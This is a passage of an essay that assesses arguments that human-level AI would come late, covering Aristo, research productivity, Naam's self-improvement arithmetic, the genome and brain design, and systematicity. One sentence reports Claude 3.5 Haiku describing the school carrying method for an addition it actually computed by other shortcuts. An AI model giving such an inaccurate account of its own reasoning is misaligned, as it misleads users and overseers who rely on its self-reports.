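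The winner, Chaim Linhart, reached 59.31%. He estimated that searching text could account for as much as 55%, and his program gained the rest from clues such as the length and form of the answers. All three prize-winners said that a score of 80% or more would take deeper reasoning about meaning.

Three years later, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and more than 83% on those for the final year of school. These scores are not strictly comparable with the contest's, because the contest used questions from private publishers, while the eighth-grade test used 119 questions from New York State's exams. The team also left out questions that had diagrams or required a written answer, which make up about three quarters of the eighth-grade exam. Still, the rise is probably too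 large for a change of questions to explain. Aristo also averaged 93.3% on three newer exams that had played no part in its development.

Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, so the institute could compare different approaches. Some searched for text that matched an answer, and others used human-designed methods of reasoning. One of these extracted simple facts from sentences and looked for the set that best connected the question to an answer. The strongest two programs used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in words removed from ordinary text. The team trained them further, first on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions. For each question, Aristo retrieved relevant sentences, had the model use them to score each possible answer separately, and chose the answer with the highest score. These two programs accounted for most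 of Aristo's performance, and the human-designed methods of reasoning added comparatively little.

The team did not need a theory of how pupils reason about science, whichever way we read the prize-winners' prediction. The language models may have acquired a deeper kind of reasoning, but if so, they acquired it through training and nobody designed it. If they did not acquire it, then it was not necessary for a score above 90%.

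To find out what their own system could do, Clark and colleagues had to test it much as a psychologist tests a child. They wrote a program to generate 10,000 puzzles about who was tall and who was short, and asked Aristo who was *not* tall. It scored 94% without any practice on such puzzles, and still scored 75% when a question combined five conditions with a "not". But it scored only 6% on counting the objects a person was holding, well below chance, because it tended to choose "three". In another mistake unlike a pupil's, Aristo found several sentences saying that the Moon circles the Earth in 27.3 days, but chose 365 days over "30 days" when asked *about* how long this took. The team concluded that Aristo was doing some form of reasoning, but did not claim that it reasoned as people do.

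Allen and Greaves deserve credit for saying that machines should acquire general knowledge before specialised knowledge, which is the order in which Aristo's best programs learned. But they did not foresee that machines could acquire general knowledge by predicting missing words, without a theory of how children acquire it.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues still listed several abilities as largely beyond the technology of the time, including writing long answers, designing an experiment, and explaining an answer in conversation. Ordinary chatbots, which are also learned programs, can now do all of these.

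### Do ideas get harder to find?

The complexity brake might still hold as a general law of research, whatever happened in AI. The best evidence for this comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth that comes from new ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, their average productivity must have fallen.

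Doubling the density of circuits on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that produces an 18-fold drop in just over four decades. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in several other fields, and a later study mentioned by Nintil found it outside the United States.

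Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense, so one more doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first did. If that takes 18 times as many researchers, each one adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did in the 1970s. The work looks harder only if we measure progress in percentages. But percentages are the right measure for this dispute because Kurzweil's forecasts assume steady percentage growth.

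Bloom and colleagues therefore support half of what Allen and Greaves said. Each further step does demand more effort, but it need not take longer, because society can assign more people to it. Their clearest example, Moore's law, is awkward for both sides. Kurzweil used it as his model of smooth progress, and Allen and Greaves contrasted that kind of progress with the slow growth of understanding. Yet chip research was getting harder all along, and chips kept improving exponentially for decades because companies hired more researchers.

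More researchers might not find a missing theory of the mind any sooner. Adding people helped with chips because companies knew what they wanted and could divide the work among thousands of specialists. Deep learning made AI research more like chip research by giving engineers measurable targets and many separate improvements to try.

### The difficulty of designing minds

Naam argued in 2014 that minds get disproportionately harder to design as they get better. He was arguing against the idea that a machine smarter than its makers would design a still smarter one, and so on at increasing speed. His argument concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives, but it is relevant here because Allen and Greaves were disputing the date of the singularity, which could be late even if human-level AI came early.

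Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, and that a team of intelligence 1 does 4 units to build an AI of intelligence 2. In the same time, that AI can do 8 units, enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, a gain of 41%. The new AI can do 11.3 units and design a mind of intelligence 3.36, a gain of only 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the first AI. Naam gives the same percentages and the same limit. As support, he cites Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. Faster processors then helped Intel design the next ones, but the time per doubling stayed about the same.

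In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to an earlier version of Naam's calculation, in which the first AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. Naam's later figures avoid this problem, but they are still open to Gwern's objection that the calculation assumes fixed computing power. If each generation has twice the computing power of the last, the same *N*² rule gives intelligences of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without limit. Naam did say that his projections left out new hardware from Moore's law.

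If hardware is fixed, the outcome depends on how much software improves as AI does more research. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a threshold above which each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last, and below which each comes more slowly. Naam's *N*² rule falls below the threshold because doubling the work raises intelligence by only about 41%. But he offered the rule as an analogy with chemistry, not as a measurement of how hard minds are to design.

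Gwern also argues that diminishing returns can leave room for very large effects. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Evolution still produced the human brain, and people changed the world with it. A problem that is hard to solve exactly can also be easier to solve well enough. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

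Naam's own leading example turned out to illustrate this. He chose protein folding, in which a chain of molecules takes on its three-dimensional shape, to show that some problems had stayed hard even as computing became trillions of times cheaper. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from proteins whose shapes scientists already knew, rather than solving the equations that had made the problem so hard.

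### Programs that nobody fully understands

Engineers can read every parameter of a language model, but they usually cannot tell from the parameters why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have traced some abilities to particular parts of a network, though nobody has a complete account of how any large model works. Clark and colleagues knew which sentences Aristo had retrieved, but found it much harder to interpret how BERT used them.

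This is strong evidence against the premise that understanding must come first. Engineers matched people at school exams, translation and many other tasks without knowing how the brain does them, and without fully knowing how their own programs do them. To train these programs, they did need to know how to calculate corrections to the parameters, which designs learn reliably, and what data to use, and they learned much of this by trial and error. Allen and Greaves might have counted this knowledge as the new science they were waiting for, but they had expected researchers to explain faculties such as self-reflection and insight before building them, which nobody did.

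Allen and Greaves predicted that there would be no singularity by 2045. That year is still 19 years away, so they may still be right, but anyone who defends their prediction now needs a different argument for it, such as that returns to AI research diminish as fast as Naam supposed.

The complexity brake may still apply to the study of trained models. People now study these models much as they study natural systems, and a larger model gives them more to explain. This makes it harder to predict where a model will fail, such as Aristo's failure at counting, and harder to know when to trust it. The brake would delay human-level AI only if developers or governments refused to proceed with systems they could not explain, or if some necessary ability proved impossible to train without a theory of how it works.

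## Does a small genome show that the brain's design is simple?

Kurzweil had argued from the small size of the genome since at least 2001, before his dispute with Allen and Greaves. He used the argument partly to answer people who thought that software equal to a brain would need trillions of lines of code. If he was right, the software is not too big for anyone to write, and critics lose one reason for expecting it to come late.

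### The genome and the wiring

DNA carries information in a sequence of base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so two bits are enough to record it. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. Adding the Y chromosome brings the total to about 3.1 billion. At two bits each, that makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how much space a complete list of these connections would take. To pick out one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The comparison then runs as follows:

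- 100 trillion connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes
- 460 terabytes ÷ 775 megabytes = about 600,000

So the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, even if it encoded nothing else. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to specify every one. In larger animals the genome must encode rules for wiring, and a short rule can cover any number of neurons. Zador's simplest example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which can produce a grid of any size.

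Moravec had drawn the same conclusion in 1998. He thought an insect's genome was long enough to specify the connections among its hundred thousand neurons, but that the human genome was far too short to do the same for the human brain. He inferred that the human brain starts out as largely regular structures, which learning then trims.

### Kurzweil's changing figure

Kurzweil put the genome's useful information below 775 megabytes because the genome contains repeated sequences, such as Alu, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. On Edge in 2001 he estimated it at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. A year later, in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, he lowered the estimate to 12 million. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave a range of 30 to 100 million. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million, according to a press report that the biologist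 PZ Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

Actual compression programs come nowhere near these figures. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, tested several programs that shrink DNA data without losing any of it, and the best reduced a human genome to 561 megabytes. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports that a language model trained on DNA did about as well, at 1.47 bits per base pair. One reason the results are still so large is that each copy of a repeated sequence has picked up its own mutations, so the copies are no longer identical. Programs can shrink a person's genome to about 4 megabytes, but only by listing how it differs from another human genome that the computer already has.

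Kurzweil's figures look better as estimates of how much of the genome is functional. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compared mammalian genomes to find stretches of DNA where natural selection has removed insertions and deletions. It estimated that these make up 8.2% of the human genome, or about 64 of its 775 megabytes. Estimates from other evolutionary studies range from 3% to 15%, or 23 to 116 megabytes, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. The ENCODE project's estimate was 80%, but it counted any DNA that showed one of several kinds of biochemical activity.

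| Estimate | Megabytes | How many times longer the wiring list is |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 775 | 600,000 |
| Compressed without loss (Silva and colleagues) | 561 | 820,000 |
| Under natural selection (Rands and colleagues) | 64 | 7 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 23 | 20 million |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | 12 | 39 million |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | 30 to 100 | 5 million to 15 million |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 | 9 million |

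His conclusion does not depend on which figure is right. Even the uncompressed genome, at 775 megabytes, is hundreds of thousands of times too small to hold the wiring list, and software companies routinely handle programs of that size. The step to "a million lines of code" is much weaker. It allows 25 bytes per line, which treats DNA as a programming language and assumes that engineers could express the same design just as compactly.

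### The dispute with Myers

Myers, who taught at the University of Minnesota, Morris, disputed the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he argued. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact, so anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development to work out the brain's design.

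One of his examples was RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long that helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effects on others, because they could not work it out from the sequence. Myers mocked the idea that 12 bytes of code could stand for such a protein. That figure is unfair, since he seems to have divided the protein's length by 16, Kurzweil's overall compression ratio. Compression saves space on repeated stretches and would barely shrink a gene that occurs once. But the example does show how little we can learn about what a protein does from its sequence alone. Myers predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020, and he was right, even though AlphaFold 2 could predict proteins' shapes that year.

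Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He expected scientists to learn it by studying the brain itself, and to take two decades, not the one decade given in the press report. He used the genome only to set a limit on how complicated the design could be before experience shaped it. He also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has a module of four types of neurons that occurs about ten billion times.

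Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the information in a seed does not limit a process in which later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and then announces how little information it takes to create every operating system and computer game. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron is also unique, and that these differences matter even though the genome does not specify them.

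The neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual stimulation to develop, and binocular depth perception needs sight in both eyes.

### What the genome limits

The dispute is easier to settle with a precise measure of information. Mathematicians define the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length of its shortest description. As *The complexity landscape of viral genomes* sets it out, this is the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops:

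K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, written as a string of symbols, and U is a computer that can run any program p. The first million digits of π look random, but a few lines of code can print them, so their shortest description is short. The calculation takes many steps that depend on one another in complicated ways, but this doesn't make the program longer.

By this measure, Myers was wrong if he meant that interactions alone add information. Cells that follow fixed rules can build something that looks far more complicated than the rules, but its shortest description is no longer than the rules and their starting conditions. Any further information has to come from outside the genome. Kurzweil's megabytes measure only the genome, but a full description of a brain would also include the egg cell and the chemistry that act on the genome, and everything that chance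 and experience contribute.

To run a genome on a computer, a programmer would need another program to do what the egg and its chemistry do for an embryo. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to a recipe, which can leave out the chemistry and physics of baking because "those are just given". They propose that the genome is a compressed model of the organism which development unpacks, and they stress that the embryo also has to build the machinery for unpacking it as it grows. Kolmogorov complexity allows for this extra program, since it is exact only up to a constant that depends on the computer or language, but the constant could be large here.

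Nobody knows how long that extra program would be. It might be fairly short, because the laws of chemistry are compact and the genome encodes most of the cell's working parts. But it could still take far too long to run, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time. This is the strongest part of Myers's case, but it applies only to growing a brain in simulation. Kurzweil wanted to copy what the brain's regions do, which might not require simulating chemistry.

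Chance adds a great deal of detail to a brain. Random events inside cells make even genetically identical animals differ, and *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) lists such noise among the influences that make an organism impossible to predict from its genome alone. If every neuron is unique, a complete description of one person's brain is enormous. But someone who wants to build a working brain, rather than copy a particular one, does not need to reproduce those random details. If neurons only have to differ from one another, a random number generator can supply the variation.

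The Intel comparison applies to what a brain learns from experience. A genome does not contain the languages, faces and skills that a person will learn, just as a processor's design does not contain the software that people later write for it. A language model's short training code also does not contain what the model learns from text. Novella's examples also concern experience, but the visual cortex can develop from ordinary sights rather than any particular scene, and a programmer could supply such sights as training data.

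Kurzweil was therefore justified in using the genome to reject an estimate of trillions of lines of code, at least for the part of the design that people inherit. But a limit on the design's length doesn't show how long it will take to discover, which was another of Myers's complaints. Kurzweil had offered no measure of how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn, so he had no basis for predicting when they would understand its design.

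### Short programs can be hard to find

A critic can accept everything Kurzweil said about the genome and still expect the software to be late, because a short program may be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

The number of possible programs makes this objection seem overwhelming. A 25-megabyte program has 200 million bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of that size. That is about 10 to the power of 60 million, while the observable universe has about 10 to the power of 80 atoms. No computer could ever try more than a negligible share of these programs.

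But the same arithmetic would make almost any program impossible to find. Engineers wrote Microsoft Word, which by Kurzweil's account takes up more space than the useful part of the genome. The smallest GPT-2's parameters fill about 4 billion bits, which gives 10 to the power of 1.2 billion possible settings, and training still finds one that produces fluent English. Engineers and training procedures can find such programs because they don't pick them at random.

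The difficulty of a search depends less on the number of possible programs than on the share that work and whether a failed attempt shows how to get closer. If one program in a million worked, a blind search would need about a million tries on average, however many programs there were in total. If only one string of 200 million bits worked, a search that revealed only whether each guess was right would be hopeless. But if the searcher also learned how many bits were correct, they could flip one bit at a time, keep each change that raised the count, and finish within about 200 million tries.

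Real searches fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows where the search for a mind falls. Evolution must have had a good deal of guidance, since the number of animals that have ever lived is tiny compared with 10 to the power of 60 million. But a guided search can still get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. On Edge, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that this would happen to anyone who simply set up a huge evolutionary algorithm and waited for human intelligence.

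Kurzweil proposed to avoid the problem by copying the brain's design. His forecast therefore depends on how quickly neuroscience can uncover that design. Allen and Greaves disputed how quickly this could happen, and the genome's small size cannot settle the question. AI researchers eventually left most of the search to training instead.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador used almost the same arithmetic as Kurzweil but argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring they are born with, and much less to clever methods of learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. On this view, the wiring rules in the genome are extremely valuable because evolution selected them over hundreds of millions of years. They are short because everything an animal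 inherits has to fit in its genome, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

He suggested that the bottleneck might even be an advantage, since short rules are more likely to work in new situations. In support, he noted that a lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of a human's, so evolution could have given people a longer genome. This evidence is weak because most of the DNA in a very large genome may do nothing.

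In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether so few rules could specify a network that works from the start. They used a small neural network to represent the genome and a large one to represent the brain. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of 0s and 1s. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network one connection at a time.

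To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They started the next round from the small network's imperfect copy, and for the simplest task they repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well a newly generated large network performed before any training.

| Task | Compression | Before training | Fully trained |
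|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on both tasks. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score fell to that level, which shows that the arrangement of the connections mattered, not just their typical strengths. On the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the main test used only 4.9-fold compression. Uncompressed cheetahs often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

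Support for Zador's idea that short rules generalise better was otherwise mixed. A compressed network trained on photographs was as useful for learning to read house numbers as the full network, although it passed on 92 times fewer parameters. Compression gave the network a head start in this test but did not make it learn any faster afterwards. A network compressed for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections.

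These results show that a few thousand numbers can specify a network hundreds of times larger that works immediately. This is still far from what a genome achieves. Alexei Koulakov, another member of the team, estimates that the cortex would need a 400,000-fold compression, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Scientists Unlock Nature's Data Compression Secret*. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should compress larger networks more, because labels grow slowly, from 10 bits for a thousand neurons to 20 bits for a million. They have not shown this for networks close to the size of a brain.

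The experiments are also poor evidence about how hard such rules are to find, because the researchers had two aids that evolution lacks. They could calculate which way to adjust every parameter, and they could copy the results of training back into the "genome". A search without these aids can still succeed on a small scale. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary method in 2022 to adjust the chances that different types of cell connect, and obtained networks that could control movement without learning. Short rules make this kind of search easier because there are fewer numbers to adjust.

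*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to networks with memory. The network grows by adding copies of one module, and a small generator network supplies the connections between modules. One of the tasks is to report whether the number of 1s among the last few digits of a sequence is odd or even. When the researchers trained the connections directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of digits the network had to remember. With the generator, it stayed nearly constant. Networks with small modules were also more robust to disturbances in their connections. The tasks are still very simple.

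Evidence from the fruit fly suggests that both the general rules of a brain's wiring and its exact connections matter. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a model built from a fly's measured wiring with versions whose wiring is partly random. Random versions with the same total wiring length and the same mix of short and long connections were always slightly less accurate than the model with the measured wiring. Some versions that broke these limits were more accurate, so the fly's wiring seems to be a good compromise between accuracy and keeping connections short.

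## Does intelligence need a particular cognitive architecture?

Many cognitive scientists have claimed that thinking requires a particular cognitive architecture. If they are right, a program with the wrong architecture will never think, no matter how fast the computer is or how long the program is trained. Human-level AI would then be impossible until someone designed the right one.

### Systematic thought

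In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument against neural networks on the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise one sentence without knowing how to say the next.

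Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The mind builds the thought that John loves the girl from the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John, so anyone who can think one can think the other. They called an architecture classical if it works on structured symbols in this way. A simple network might instead have one unit that becomes active when John loves the girl and another for the reverse, and it could learn the first without learning the second. They thought animals were systematic too, and were prepared to bet that nobody would find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

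They also argued that networks had the wrong kind of memory. Adding memory to a classical computer leaves its program unchanged, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. This argument is weaker now, because a transformer applies the same parameters to short and long passages, so its input text serves as additional memory, up to a limit its developers set.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so such representations could not be the real point of disagreement. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that a network could implement a classical architecture, much as transistors implement a word processor, and said that the classical theory would then still be the correct account of the mind. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma in which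 networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they were supposed to replace.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either lack the classical architecture that thinking requires or merely implement it. Either outcome counts against networks as a theory of the human mind, but only the first counts against them in a forecast of AI. If training can produce a classical architecture inside a network, engineers would not have to design one, even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about what thinking requires.

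### Rules, objects and causes

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, turned the argument into a claim about how networks generalise. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people use variables, which stand for anything of a given kind, and apply rules to them. In one of his examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it produced 1110, because it had never needed to put a 1 in the last place. A person would probably have inferred the rule "repeat the number". Marcus and colleagues also found in 1999 that seven-month-old babies could recognise a pattern such as "ga ti ga" in syllables they had not heard before.

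In 2018 Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. He proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols, rather than abandoning deep learning.

Brenden Lake and colleagues put more weight on what children know early in life. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), they argued that machines needed an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, such as the knowledge that objects persist and that people have goals, and that they should learn models of cause and effect instead of only recognising patterns. Their main example was Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, a DeepMind network scored less than a tenth of what a professional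 games tester managed after two hours of practice.

Four years later, Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learned a model of each game and used it to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score over 26 Atari games was higher than the human testers', though it did very poorly on Frostbite itself. The median result supports Lake's emphasis on models, although EfficientZero learned its models without being given any physics.

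Two writers on the mind, Steven Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter, raised similar doubts about the singularity. Pinker, who had criticised a network model of the English past tense in 1988, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that processing power was not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He was right, but neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had claimed otherwise. Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told the same magazine that he doubted the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, because intelligence was far more complex than believers in the singularity thought.

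In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon surpass people. He had long associated thought with loops, in which a mind represents itself, and he was astonished that anything like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. A language model does have a loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but this loop is far simpler than anything Hofstadter had described. He remained critical of the models' prose, and complained in *The Atlantic* that summer about GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice. His reversal matters mainly because he had expected a specific feature to be necessary and had come to doubt it.

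### From chess to Go to everyday thinking

Duch held that a machine needs the proper structure as well as speed. He suggested something close to a test in April 1998, in the same commentary in which Hanson questioned Moravec. Duch thought the structure was fairly simple for chess, which needs graphs and a search guided by rules of thumb, but much more complex for Go and even more complex for everyday thinking.

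Moravec answered the same day by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, whereas he thought computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. He therefore thought scale mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. He added that evolution had reached the human brain through small steps, each useful in itself, and that engineers could do the same. The comparison with mice shows that a large shortage of computing power could have hidden a good design, but not that any particular design would work once the shortage ended.

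Go players have far more moves to choose from than chess players, and programmers had never found a good formula for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2016, learned to make these judgements. One network trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it could predict their next move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. A search program used both networks to decide which sequences of moves to explore. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March.

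The structure that mattered for Go was much like the one for chess, with learned judgement in place of hand-written rules of thumb. In 2017 DeepMind simplified it further with AlphaGo Zero, which used one network and was given the rules of Go but no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then used nearly the same program for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

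Search was still a designed part of AlphaGo Zero, and an important one. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. With a gap that large, the weaker player should win almost no games. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind later trained a transformer to play chess at grandmaster level without search, but it learned from positions that the chess program Stockfish had evaluated by search.

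AlphaGo's successors also had a weakness that supports the critics. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on similar principles. Their program learned to lure KataGo into losing a large group of stones arranged in a loop. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the trick to win 14 of 15 games against a comparable program. People easily notice the danger once they know what to look for. A later version built on a transformer was also vulnerable, so the fault was not limited to one network design.

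Everyday thinking is harder to test, but Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a way in 2011. In his Winograd schemas, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy, and if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, little better than guessing. By 2019 a version of RoBERTa, one of the models that Aristo used, got 90% right on the standard set, though word patterns may have helped it on some questions. Chatbots now answer much broader questions about everyday life, so it is hard to maintain that only a specially structured program could begin to answer them.

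### Commands that combine

Unlike games, SCAN tests systematicity directly. Lake and Marco Baroni designed the test and published it in 2018. A network had to translate simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP. The 20,910 commands combined a few verbs with words such as "left", "twice" and "and".

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best ones got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained other networks on many commands containing "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself. A person who knew what "walk twice" meant would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also did badly when the correct answer was longer than any in their training. These failures were much what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

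Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters could pass a similar test. They showed 25 people a few invented words paired with coloured circles. One word might stand for a red circle and another mean "repeat three times". People gave the systematically correct answer to new combinations about 81% of the time. The researchers then trained the transformer on thousands of small, similar puzzles, each with a different set of meanings, so that it could not succeed by memorising them. The transformer scored about 82% and made some of the same mistakes as people, though partly because its training included those mistakes.

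The same method nearly eliminated errors on SCAN's "jump" commands, which an ordinarily trained transformer could not handle. It changed how the network was trained without adding a symbol-processing component. The network still failed when answers had to be longer than those it had practised. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found a way around the length problem by showing a large language model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and solve them in turn. The model then got at least 99% of the long commands right, against 16% with ordinary step-by-step examples. However, people had supplied the method for breaking up the commands.

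A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can point out that these networks can become systematic but don't have to, whereas people always are. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. The model failed to recall a fact in an unfamiliar direction. It can usually answer both questions when the sentence is in front of it, and people also recall some things better in one direction. Still, the result shows that the knowledge a network stores in training can be more like a phrase book than human knowledge is.

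### Symbols inside trained networks

Researchers can also look inside a model for the structures that the critics considered necessary. Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama 3 70B patterns much like those Marcus had played to babies, in which the third item repeated either the first or the second. To find out which attention heads the model's answer depended on, they copied the activity of individual heads from one pattern to the other and checked whether the answer changed.

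They found three kinds of attention heads working in sequence. Heads in the early layers replaced each token with something like a variable, which recorded its place in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predicted which variable should come next. Heads in later layers looked up the token that the variable stood for and produced it. This is close to the mechanism Marcus had said was missing.

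Also in 2025, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière watched such a mechanism develop. They trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable could take its value from another, in chains up to four steps long, with irrelevant chains mixed in. At first the network guessed numbers. Then it used a crude rule that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chain by using its internal activity as a memory with addresses, like an ordinary computer's, although nobody had built such a memory into it.

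Other abilities rely on less tidy methods. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and combining them gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Training can therefore produce either a rule-like procedure or a set of shortcuts that gives the right answer, and a user can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

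These findings leave Fodor and Pylyshyn some grounds for saying that capable networks implement parts of a classical architecture. But they do not support the prediction that AI will arrive late, because engineers trained Llama 3 without knowing how to build those parts.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

A model trained on most of the internet may solve a problem because it has seen a similar one before. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed the ARC puzzles to reduce that advantage. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas about objects, numbers, shapes and goals, the sort of early knowledge that Lake and colleagues emphasised. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, follows Chollet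 in defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience.

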